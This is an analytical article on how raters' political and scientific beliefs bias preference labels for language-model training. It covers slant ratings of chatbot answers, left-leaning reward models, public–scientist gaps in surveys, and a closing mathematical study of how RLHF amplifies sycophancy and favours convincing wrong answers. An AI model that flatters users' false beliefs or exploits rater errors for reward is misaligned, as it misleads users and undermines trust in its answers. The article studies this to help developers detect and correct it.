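In the experiments by He and colleagues, before anyone used a chatbot, conservatives were less trusting than liberals of true headlines that had already needed a fact-check. In pairs of one liberal and one conservative, the liberal had the higher trust rating more often than the conservative did, by 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 28 in the second. The groups did not differ significantly on true headlines from two major news agencies. Splitting the ratings by politics would therefore have identified the headlines that one group trusted too little. It could not have shown which group was wrong, since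 the same gap would appear if the headlines were false and liberals trusted them too much.

Comparing Democratic with Republican workers would miss one of the largest errors found by Draws and colleagues. Their US workers overrated statements by the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 points on average, compared with 0.08 for the Australian Liberals. The workers' own party had no significant effect on their errors, and both groups overrated the same statements. The sample included only 30 statements from each Australian party, so the difference in error may come from those particular statements.

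The flag would also be unstable, because whether the developer saw a split would have depended on which workers took part and which background question they answered. Three crowds rated the same 180 statements. In the first, discernment differed by political views but not by party. In the second, Republicans overrated truthfulness more than others did. In the third, party made no significant difference.

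Averages can also hide differences between groups of raters. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was. Both groups had the same average, but the men chose the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. With so few raters, the difference could be due to chance, but comparing averages would miss it even if it were real.

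Small groups also create false alarms. Suppose two raters from each of two groups compare a pair of answers, and all four choose at random. The share choosing the first answer will differ between the groups by an average of 37.5 percentage points. A developer can correct for this by randomly reassigning the raters to groups many times and checking whether the gap between the real groups is larger than most of the gaps between the random ones. Each rater's labels should stay together during reassignment. Otherwise, one person's unusual habits, which Orlikowski and colleagues found to be more predictable than group patterns, could look like a difference between groups.

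Which groups are compared matters more than the statistics used to compare them. Democrats and Republicans in the US may know equally little about an Australian politician's claim on household energy bills. Comparing their labels with those of a few Australian raters would be more likely to expose an error.

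## Political answers without an agreed correct response

Professional fact-checkers can determine whether a politician's claim about crime figures is true, but not whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A rater can still prefer one answer to that question over another, or say that an answer leans left. These judgements don't measure accuracy, but they are easy to mistake for measures of it because political answers usually mix opinions with facts.

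### How Americans rate the slant of chatbot answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and judged which way each answer leaned politically. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the study collected 180,126 assessments, or 18 per person.

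Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that people saw the answers from OpenAI's o3 as left-leaning on 27 of 30 topics.

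Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. xAI's models had the second largest, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, promotes them as unbiased. When the team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok had the largest perceived slant, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of five major models (Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article by Hall).

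The team also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and people found them less slanted and of higher quality. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted highest for quality, ahead of answers that leaned their own way. However, the cause could run in either direction, because people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted.

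Some newer models seem to have moved towards presenting both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test in which most of six leading models leaned left, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

### Why a slant rating is not an accuracy label

Harrison reports that Hall acknowledges people may not always perceive accurate information as neutral. Hall suspects that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as biased. The researchers doubt that this explains their own results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values and because members of both parties saw a slant. This is a reasonable defence of the study, but a developer who used the same ratings on more factual questions could not rely on it.

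Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. One possible answer is yes, and another is that scientists are evenly divided. A rater who thinks of climate change as a partisan dispute may call the first answer left-leaning and the second neutral. If the developer treats the less slanted answer as better, this rater's label favours the false answer. Agreement between Democratic and Republican raters would not help, because both can recognise a statement as typical of the left whether or not it is true.

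Training on such labels could also teach a model to hedge where it shouldn't. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, which Free Systems cites as a warning against neutrality at all costs. In general preference data, hedges were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, but people seemed to like them in political answers, so a developer can't assume that raters respond to hedging the same way in every domain.

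AI judges don't provide a neutral standard either. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three AI judges scored political answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). They gave an average score of 15.5 to an answer written to be balanced. Seven of the eight models tested leaned left, with an average score of about 30. If the balanced answer marks the true centre, about half of that lean came from the judges. But this estimate relies on one answer, and whether that answer is balanced is a matter of opinion.

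### Reward models and matched political statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found a left-leaning bias in reward models trained without preference labels, so left-leaning raters may not be the only source of a model's political lean. The models tested are older and mostly much smaller than current ones, so the size of the lean may not carry over.

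The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, a dataset they call TwinViews. Each pair contains a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. One pair sets equal rights for LGBTQ+ people against the view that marriage should be only between a man and a woman. The team then recorded the scores that two kinds of reward model gave these statements:

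- Three publicly available reward models, trained on human preferences, all scored left-leaning statements higher on average.
- The team trained other reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, and four datasets of everyday facts, science questions, common misconceptions and claims based on Wikipedia. Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations.

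In both groups, larger models usually leaned further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a comparison of chatbots' answers with the positions of German parties.

To see which topics were responsible, Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = model effect + topic effect + (β + γ) × R

R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The model and topic effects allow for some models giving higher scores in general and some topics attracting higher scores from either side. β is the difference between right and left for a baseline topic, and γ is how much another topic departs from it. The lean on a topic is therefore β + γ, and a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

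| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (β alone) | −0.52 | −0.05 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The original table can mislead because it lists γ instead of the sum. For immigration, γ is +0.17 in the preference-trained models, but left-leaning statements still scored 0.35 higher than right-leaning ones.

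Fulay and colleagues name climate, energy and labour unions as topics with an especially strong left lean. Only renewable energy differs significantly from the baseline in both the preference-trained models and the models trained on facts. Climate differs significantly only in the preference-trained models, and labour unions only in the models trained on facts. The reversal on taxation is also uncertain in the preference-trained models, where the published standard errors imply a margin of roughly ±0.23 around +0.13, so there may be no lean at all. The reversal is clearer in the models trained on facts, though very small.

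If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with the gap of 1.37 on climate would choose the left-leaning statement about 80% of the time. With a gap of 0.05, the baseline for the models trained on facts, a model would choose it 51% of the time. The models trained on facts therefore lean left consistently but usually only slightly.

### What could explain the lean

The left-leaning statements may contain more true claims, at least on some topics. Fulay and colleagues cite research on partisan differences in trust in science and in susceptibility to misinformation, but they did not check whether the TwinViews statements were true. Many of the statements contain factual claims. For example, one pair contrasts the claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs with the claim that subsidies distort the market. A useful follow-up would separate such pairs from those that express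 only values. If the lean persisted in the values-only pairs, differences in factual accuracy could not fully explain it.

Political content in the training facts is a less likely cause of the lean. The researchers found such content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it.

They also tested whether superficial wording caused the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model might penalise the word instead of the falsehood. The team trained a simple classifier using only words and phrases of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for one dataset, which contained facts written by other AI models, but its results had no clear relationship to the lean in the other three. This makes simple wording an unlikely general explanation, though the classifier can't detect subtler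 differences in style.

It is harder to rule out that GPT-3.5 wrote more persuasive statements for the left than for the right. Two of the researchers read samples and found no unsuitable statements, but an AI check gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal and right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. The checking model may have been biased, or some right-leaning statements may have sounded liberal. One, for example, argued for school choice in terms of parents' freedom to choose options that "align with their values". Statements written by committed supporters of each side would make a better test.

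Finally, the lean may come from pretraining, when a model learns from text before anyone trains it on preferences or selected facts. The model could learn that scientific language and left-leaning positions often appear together, and later score both highly.

### Where in training the lean arises

Later research supports a role for pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preference data. The reward models then scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". The Llama-based model scored words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, while the Gemma-based model scored words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training but then persisted, and mitigating it took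 roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But these are not left–right differences, and comparing two base models can't reveal a lean that both share.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples from six training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by ratios between 1.7:1 and 6.3:1, though more than 90% of documents were neutral. The ratio was 2.55:1 in the Pile, the collection used to pretrain Pythia. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88 on average). The correlation for Pythia was weaker, at 0.66, and not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers.

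Other studies point to post-training, the later stage that includes preference labels. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training also includes example answers and other choices by the developer, so this result does not isolate the effect of human raters, despite the paper's title. A preference between countries may also have different causes from a left–right lean.

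Base models are also hard to measure. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) notes that they often ignore instructions or produce incoherent text, which could hide a political lean until after post-training. If post-training does add to the lean, raters may not have intended it. The paper suggests that they may follow prevailing cultural norms or choose what they believe their employer wants.

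An experiment gives stronger evidence that training text can change a model's politics. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained further on political articles from Wikipedia and the other on political articles from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopaedia. The Wikipedia version adopted the positions of left-leaning users more often than those of right-leaning users, by 13.1 percentage points. In the Grokipedia version, the difference was −1.2 points. Switching encyclopaedias had a smaller effect on a larger model. The experiment doesn't show how much of the model's original lean came from training text.

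A developer who finds a political lean in a trained model can't conclude that the raters caused it. It is better to examine the labels before training and to separate the factual parts of each answer from the rest.

### Splitting a minimum-wage question

Suppose a user asks whether a state should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. A label on the whole answer combines several judgements, which need different kinds of evidence:

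| Part of the question | What can settle it | Label it can support |
|---|---|---|
| How much more would a full-time worker on $12 earn? | Arithmetic: $3 × 40 hours × 52 weeks = $6,240 a year before tax, if hours stay the same | Correct or incorrect |
| How many workers earn less than $15 now? | Official wage statistics | Correct or incorrect, within a margin of error |
| How many jobs would the increase cost? | Studies of similar increases, which may disagree | Economists' estimates, with a range |
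| Are higher wages for many people worth some job losses? | No evidence alone | A preference, with a record of who holds it |
| Does the answer treat both sides fairly? | Readers' perceptions | A slant rating, reported by party |

The third row is factual even though economists may not agree on a number. A developer can't mark an estimate wrong just because one economist prefers a different estimate. But if any study has found job losses, the developer can mark as false a claim that none ever has.

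To see why the value judgement needs its own label, suppose the increase affects 100,000 workers. If 2,000 lose their jobs, 49 workers get a raise for every job lost. If 10,000 lose their jobs, that falls to 9. A rater who requires at least 20 raises per lost job would support the policy in the first case and oppose it in the second. Someone who requires only 5 would support it in both. When a rater prefers an answer in favour of the increase, we can't tell from the label whether the reason is a low threshold, which can't be an error, or a mistaken belief about job losses.

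A developer could first have economists check the factual claims with the recommendation removed, so that their view of the policy is less likely to affect the check. Raters could then compare two answers that contain the same verified facts but make different recommendations. Their labels would mostly reflect values, though style could still affect them. A 60–40 split would describe that rater pool, and adding raters would not make the majority's view correct. The developer could also train the model to explain the trade-off without recommending either side.

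Checking claims one at a time still misses what an answer leaves out. When the researchers asked about the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime. People saw the answer as left-leaning. Deterrence is a factual question, though a hard one, so Free Systems goes too far in saying that contested political issues have no ground truth. Before collecting labels, a developer could ask people from both parties which facts any answer should cover, then check each answer against that list.

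## Scientific questions on which the public and scientists disagree

On some questions, nearly all scientists give one answer and much of the public gives another. Pollsters have asked both groups the same questions, so a developer can find some of these disagreements before collecting preference labels. If most people in a country hold a false belief, raters hired there may prefer answers that repeat it.

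### What each group said

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, ran the best-known comparison in 2014. It surveyed 2,002 US adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, and published the results in *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015). The two groups differed by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of 13 questions. A chapter of the full report, *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015), gives the wording:

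| Answer | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food is generally safe to eat (not unsafe) | 88% | 37% |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity (not natural patterns, and not "no solid evidence" of warming) | 87% | 50% |
| Humans and other living things have evolved over time (not existed in their present form since the beginning) | 98% | 65% |
| Childhood vaccines such as those for measles and polio should be required (not left to parents) | 86% | 68% |

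Whether preference labels track the truth depends less on the size of the gap between scientists and the public than on which side most of the public takes. Suppose raters are drawn from members of the public who have an opinion, and each independently picks the answer that matches their own belief. On GM food, 39% of these people say it is safe, so a majority of eleven raters would favour the correct answer only 23% of the time. On evolution, 68% give the scientists' answer, so a majority of eleven would be right 89% of the time despite the 33-point gap. On climate, the public splits almost evenly, so the labels would look random.

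Small changes in a question can change whether a majority of the public agrees. Only 35% said that humans evolved through natural processes such as natural selection, while 24% said that a supreme being guided evolution, and whether one did is partly a religious question. When Pew asked only whether there is solid evidence that the Earth has been getting warmer, 72% said yes. A survey result therefore applies to a narrow set of comparisons, not to "evolution" or "climate" as a whole.

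### Settled facts, open questions and policies

The vaccine question in the table is about whether to require vaccines, and someone can think vaccines are safe and still want parents to decide. When Pew asked about safety in a separate February 2015 survey, 83% of the public said the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is generally safe for healthy children and 9% said it is not. A developer who relied on the question about requirements would have overestimated the risk of wrong labels on vaccine safety.

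Agreement among scientists doesn't turn a policy into a fact either:

| | Scientists mostly agree | Scientists are divided |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a question of fact | Evolution (98%), safety of GM food (88%), cause of climate change (87%) | Whether food grown with pesticides is safe (68% yes, 31% no) |
| Mainly a question of policy or values | Using animals in research (89% in favour), requiring vaccines (86%) | Building more nuclear power plants (65% in favour), more fracking (31% in favour) |

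Only the questions in the top-left cell have an answer that a developer could use as a reference. On pesticides, a developer could mark an answer wrong for claiming that scientists all agree, but not for leaning one way. The pesticide question is also too broad to have one answer, since it covers many chemicals and doses. A laboratory can settle a narrower question, such as whether the residue on a batch of apples exceeds a legal limit.

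The AAAS figures are also only a rough guide to what specialists think, because the society covers every discipline and anyone can join. Among its earth scientists, 89% blamed climate change on human activity, about the same share as among all members. But Pew cites an analysis of publications in which 97–98% of climate researchers supported the main conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A developer should use the general survey to find disputed questions, then rely on specialists' views to decide which answer is correct.

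### Party lines and changes over time

A politically balanced rater pool would fix few of these problems. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015) divides the public's answers by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The third column is the average of the two parties:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Evenly balanced pool | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
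| Humans are causing climate change | 71% | 27% | 49% | 87% |
| Humans have evolved | 72% | 57% | 65% | 98% |
| Vaccines should be required | 74% | 64% | 69% | 86% |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe | 23% | 39% | 31% | 68% |

Balancing a pool by party would bring it closer to scientists on climate if it was mostly Republican, but further away if it was mostly Democratic. It would have almost no effect on GM food, because the parties did not differ significantly. Men were more likely than women to call GM food safe (47% compared with 28%), but both figures are below half. Hiring abroad may not help either. *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020), published by a website that promotes biotechnology, reports widespread mistrust of GM food in most of the countries surveyed.

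Comparing parties would therefore expose the climate dispute but miss the one about GM food.

Some of these figures are also out of date. In 2009, Republicans and Democrats did not differ on requiring childhood vaccines. According to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025), the share of Republicans who would require the MMR vaccine for public school fell from 79% in 2019 to 52% in October 2025, while Democrats' support held steady. Republicans' views on the vaccine itself changed less. In 2025, 78% said its benefits outweigh its risks, down from 91% in 2016. The 2025 survey did not include scientists. Views on evolution have been more stable, at least over a short period. NCSE's *Views on evolution among the public and scientists* gives the 2009 figures as 97% of scientists and 61% of the public. A developer should check the date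 of each figure and ask the actual raters a few of the same questions.

### Better-educated raters

Hiring better-educated raters would probably help on some questions. Pew Research Center estimated that 65% of people with a postgraduate degree and a high score on a six-question science quiz would call GM food safe, compared with 30% of people with a low score and no education beyond high school. For evolution, the estimates were 87% and 64%. These estimates hold people's other characteristics at their averages.

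On climate change, people who know more science may disagree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their basic science knowledge and ability to work with numbers. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike collective interference, gave an average rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and shared responsibility, gave 7.4. Higher test scores went with slightly less concern among hierarchical individualists (a correlation of −0.12) and slightly more among egalitarian communitarians (0.08), so the gap between the groups was widest among people with the highest scores.

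Kahan and colleagues' provisional explanation is that people unconsciously favour beliefs that keep them on good terms with their peers, and that knowledge makes them better at defending those beliefs. An oil worker who worries aloud about the climate may lose friends, while one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate.

However, these correlations are small. Ratings in the whole sample had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A two-standard-deviation increase in test score, from fairly low to fairly high, would lower a hierarchical individualist's rating by about 0.8 points and raise an egalitarian communitarian's by about 0.5. The groups already differed by more than 4 points. Perceived risk is also not a belief about a specific fact, since two people can agree on what causes warming and disagree about how dangerous it is.

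Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in a national survey covering six issues. People with more education or science knowledge were more politically divided on stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate, but not on GM food or nanotechnology. Knowledge of the specific topic, measured only for climate and nanotechnology, was not associated with wider division. The climate analysis included just 141 people, so it could easily have missed an effect.

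Average accuracy can rise even as political division widens. Suppose 60% of less-educated liberals and 40% of less-educated conservatives choose the correct answer, compared with 85% and 45% of better-educated liberals and conservatives. The political gap doubles from 20 points to 40, but average accuracy in a balanced pool rises from 50% to 65%. Drummond and Fischhoff found something like this for evolution: people with higher science literacy were more politically divided but also more likely to accept evolution overall. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites similar research on climate, in which highly educated people rejected the scientific consensus less often even though their views followed ideology most closely. In Kahan and colleagues' data, however, people with higher scores were very slightly less concerned about climate change overall, so the benefit of hiring better-educated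 raters is least certain on climate.

Scientific literacy may also help raters judge sources. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read about a person who disputed a scientific claim. Only those with greater scientific literacy considered whether that person had relevant expertise or a vested interest.

Telling raters to prefer the answer most scientists would give would be cheaper, but many raters don't know what that answer is. In Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*, 66% of the public said that scientists generally agree on evolution, and 65% accepted it themselves. About half of those who reject evolution know that scientists accept it, while about a quarter of those who accept it don't know that scientists do too. On climate, 57% said that scientists agree humans are causing warming,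 and 50% believed it themselves. On GM crops, 67% said that scientists do not clearly understand the health effects. The developer would have to tell raters what scientists think, and could then use that as the reference answer without asking raters at all.

### Rating arguments about climate

In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) came closer to a labelling task by recording people's beliefs and asking them to rate written arguments. Across two studies, over 2,000 Americans each read three arguments that climate change is human-caused or dangerous and three that disputed this, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. Some had 28 seconds per argument while also remembering a pattern of dots, which left little room for careful thought. Others had no such limits.

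The table shows how much higher or lower agreement with the arguments against climate change was among participants who had time to think:

| Prior belief | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts human-caused climate change | −8.1 points | −8.5 points |
| Rejects it | +13.2 points | +10.1 points |

About 15% of participants rejected human-caused climate change, so time to think lowered average agreement with arguments against it by roughly 5 points. It did not significantly change ratings of the arguments in favour, possibly because people already knew them. In a further experiment with 4,733 people, participants were more familiar with the arguments in favour, and thinking strengthened the effect of prior belief most on unfamiliar arguments.

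Party affected the ratings too, but time to think did not increase its effect. With that time, Republicans who accepted climate change moved away from the arguments against it, and those who rejected it moved towards them. Bago and colleagues therefore dispute the idea that people reason mainly to protect a political identity. They think people are more likely to be honestly checking new claims against what they already believe, although they acknowledge that their data can't rule out a desire to defend those beliefs.

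The effect on labels is the same whichever explanation is right, but the remedy may differ. If prior beliefs matter more than party, asking raters what they think causes climate change is more useful to a developer than asking how they vote. Giving raters more time may improve the average label but make some raters' labels worse. Some of the arguments against climate change also cited published studies, which raters without specialist knowledge would struggle to assess however long they had.

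### From a survey answer to a label

None of these studies measured preference labels. A survey asks for an opinion, whereas a rater reads two answers side by side, and one of them may contain an explanation that changes the rater's mind. Let s be the share of raters who already hold the correct belief. If a is how often those raters choose the correct answer, and c is how often the other raters do, then

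label accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × c

If every rater follows their belief, label accuracy equals s, the share of survey respondents who hold the correct belief. In that case a, the share of correct believers who choose the correct answer, is 1, and c, the share of sceptics who choose it, is 0. On GM food, s is about 0.39. If a is 0.9, label accuracy passes 50% once c reaches about 0.24. So if a good explanation led about a quarter of the sceptics to choose the correct answer, most labels would be correct even though most respondents hold the wrong belief.

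Labels can also be wrong more often than right when most people surveyed hold the correct belief. On evolution, about 68% do (s = 0.68). Suppose a persuasive wrong answer wins over many raters who accept evolution, so that only 65% of them choose the correct answer (a = 0.65), along with 10% of the other raters (c = 0.1). Label accuracy is then 47%.

There is little evidence on how large a and c are. In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of climate change after seeing evidence, compared with 8.8% for nanotechnology. Most participants therefore did not harden their views, but this doesn't show how many would choose a correct answer they had previously rejected. Fulay and colleagues found a lean on climate in reward models, but it may not come from raters, so it doesn't establish the size of a and c either.

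An experiment could measure a and c directly:

1. A few weeks before the labelling task, ask raters the survey question among many unrelated ones, so that they are less likely to guess its purpose.
2. Have specialists write a correct and an incorrect answer with the same tone. Write each both as a bare conclusion and with an explanation, which gives four possible pairings. Keep the two answers the same length when both have an explanation or neither does.
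3. Show each rater one randomly chosen pairing, and calculate a and c for each.
4. Ask the survey question again afterwards, including to a control group that saw no answers. This would help show whether raters changed their minds or simply preferred the better explanation.

The difference a − c is the effect of prior belief. If it shrinks when the correct answer comes with an explanation, the survey overstates the problem for well-explained answers. Estimating c to within about 5 points takes roughly 400 raters who hold the false belief for each pairing. At the rates of false belief in these studies, a developer would have to screen about 700 people to find that many for GM food and about 2,600 for climate. The experiment should also use several sets of answers on each question, because one set might contain an unusually persuasive explanation.

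## What training does with a small labelling error

If raters prefer a false answer slightly more often than the true one, optimisation can make the trained model favour the false answer strongly. It can also change what wrong answers look like, so that raters who judged the starting model's answers fairly accurately do worse on the trained model's.

### How a small lean grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their central result applies to any trait an answer can have, such as sounding confident or repeating a particular error.

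RLHF pursues high rewards while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. In the standard formula, training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how hard training pursues reward. A large β makes the penalty small. The ideal solution gives each answer this probability:

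new probability = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores one point more than another, training therefore multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(β).

Suppose each answer to a prompt is either correct or flattering and wrong, and raters prefer the flattering wrong answer 62% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49, or about 0.5. If 20% of the starting model's answers are flattering and wrong, the odds of such an answer are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With β = 4, training multiplies those odds by exp(4 × 0.5) = 7.4, which gives 1.85. After training, 1.85 / 2.85, or about 65%, of the model's answers are flattering and wrong.

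The result depends heavily on β and on the starting share, even though the labels are the same in every cell of this table:

| β | Starts at 1% | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 29% |
| 2 | 3% | 13% | 40% |
| 4 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| 8 | 36% | 74% | 93% |

The value β = 4 is only an illustration, and Shapira and colleagues examined values from 1 to 100. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so a developer can't predict a model's behaviour from the formula alone.

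### The condition for growth

The example assumes that all flattering wrong answers share one reward and all correct answers share another. Real rewards vary within each group, but when β is small, only the group averages matter.

To see why, let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other answer, and let p be the behaviour's starting share. Writing E for an average over the starting model's answers, the share after training is

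E[g × exp(βr)] / E[exp(βr)]

For small β, exp(βr) is approximately 1 + βr. Substituting this and dropping terms in β² and above gives

new share ≈ p + β × (E[g × r] − p × E[r])

The part in brackets is the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If answers that show the behaviour have an average reward of r₁ and the others have an average of r₀, then E[g × r] = p × r₁ and E[r] = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀. The formula becomes

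new share − p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Under weak optimisation, a behaviour grows if the answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. In the example, β = 0.1 would raise the share from 20% to 20.8%. At β = 4 the same formula predicts 52%, but the true share is 65%, so the formula is a guide to the direction of change, not its size.

The wrong answer's share grows slowly when the starting model rarely gives that answer, because the factor p × (1 − p) is then small. Strong optimisation can still raise the share substantially, from 1% to 36% at β = 8. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected, which is too reassuring when optimisation is strong.

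Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the reward gap. If the fit is slightly off, a large enough average still guarantees that agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. An average above 0.22 is enough when all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average.

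Flattering answers can win most comparisons against correct ones and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose 90% of the flattering answers beat a correct answer 62% of the time, but the other 10% are so crude that they win only 0.5% of the time. Raters then prefer the flattering answer in 56% of comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than the correct answer's. Label accuracy below 50% is therefore a warning that an error may grow, but it doesn't prove it will.

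### Rare errors that raters find convincing

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average, because exp(βr) rises so steeply. Shapira and colleagues give an example of a behaviour that grows at small β and shrinks at large β. A behaviour that shrinks at small β and grows at large β is more worrying for a developer.

Suppose every correct answer scores 1. Among the wrong answers, 95% are ordinary and score 0, while 5% are convincing and score 2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose a correct answer over an ordinary wrong one 73% of the time, but over a convincing wrong one only 27% of the time. If 20% of the starting model's answers are wrong, training has these effects:

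| | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 20% | 11% | 41% |
| Wrong answers that are convincing | 5% | 28% | 99% |
| Label accuracy on the model's own answers | 71% | 60% | 27% |

Weak optimisation makes wrong answers rarer, so training appears to be working. But label accuracy is already falling, because the ordinary errors disappear first. With stronger optimisation, wrong answers become twice as common as at the start, and almost all of them are convincing.

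The raters have not changed in this example. Only 1% of the starting model's answers are both wrong and convincing, so a developer who checked 50 answers would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of this kind. The map would show a domain with fairly good labels.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions with known answers. In each prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an answer the assistant had already given. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and said they thought so. For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The researchers then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human preferences.

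Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, which are small by current standards, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Style may explain part of the gap, because the instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer or less hedged.

The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N selects more strongly for high reward without any training. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the other prompts.

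This result partly follows from the method, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. Still, it shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards, but one pair of models is weak evidence. They did not measure the raters' labels, so the link from biased labels to reward gaps rests on the mathematics.

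They suspect that the labels are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, because a user with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, a developer could reduce the bias by having someone else label the answers, although a second rater may hold the same belief.

### A penalty for agreement

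Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the first example, λ is the reward gap of 0.5, and flattering wrong answers stay at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models in which agreement does not grow.

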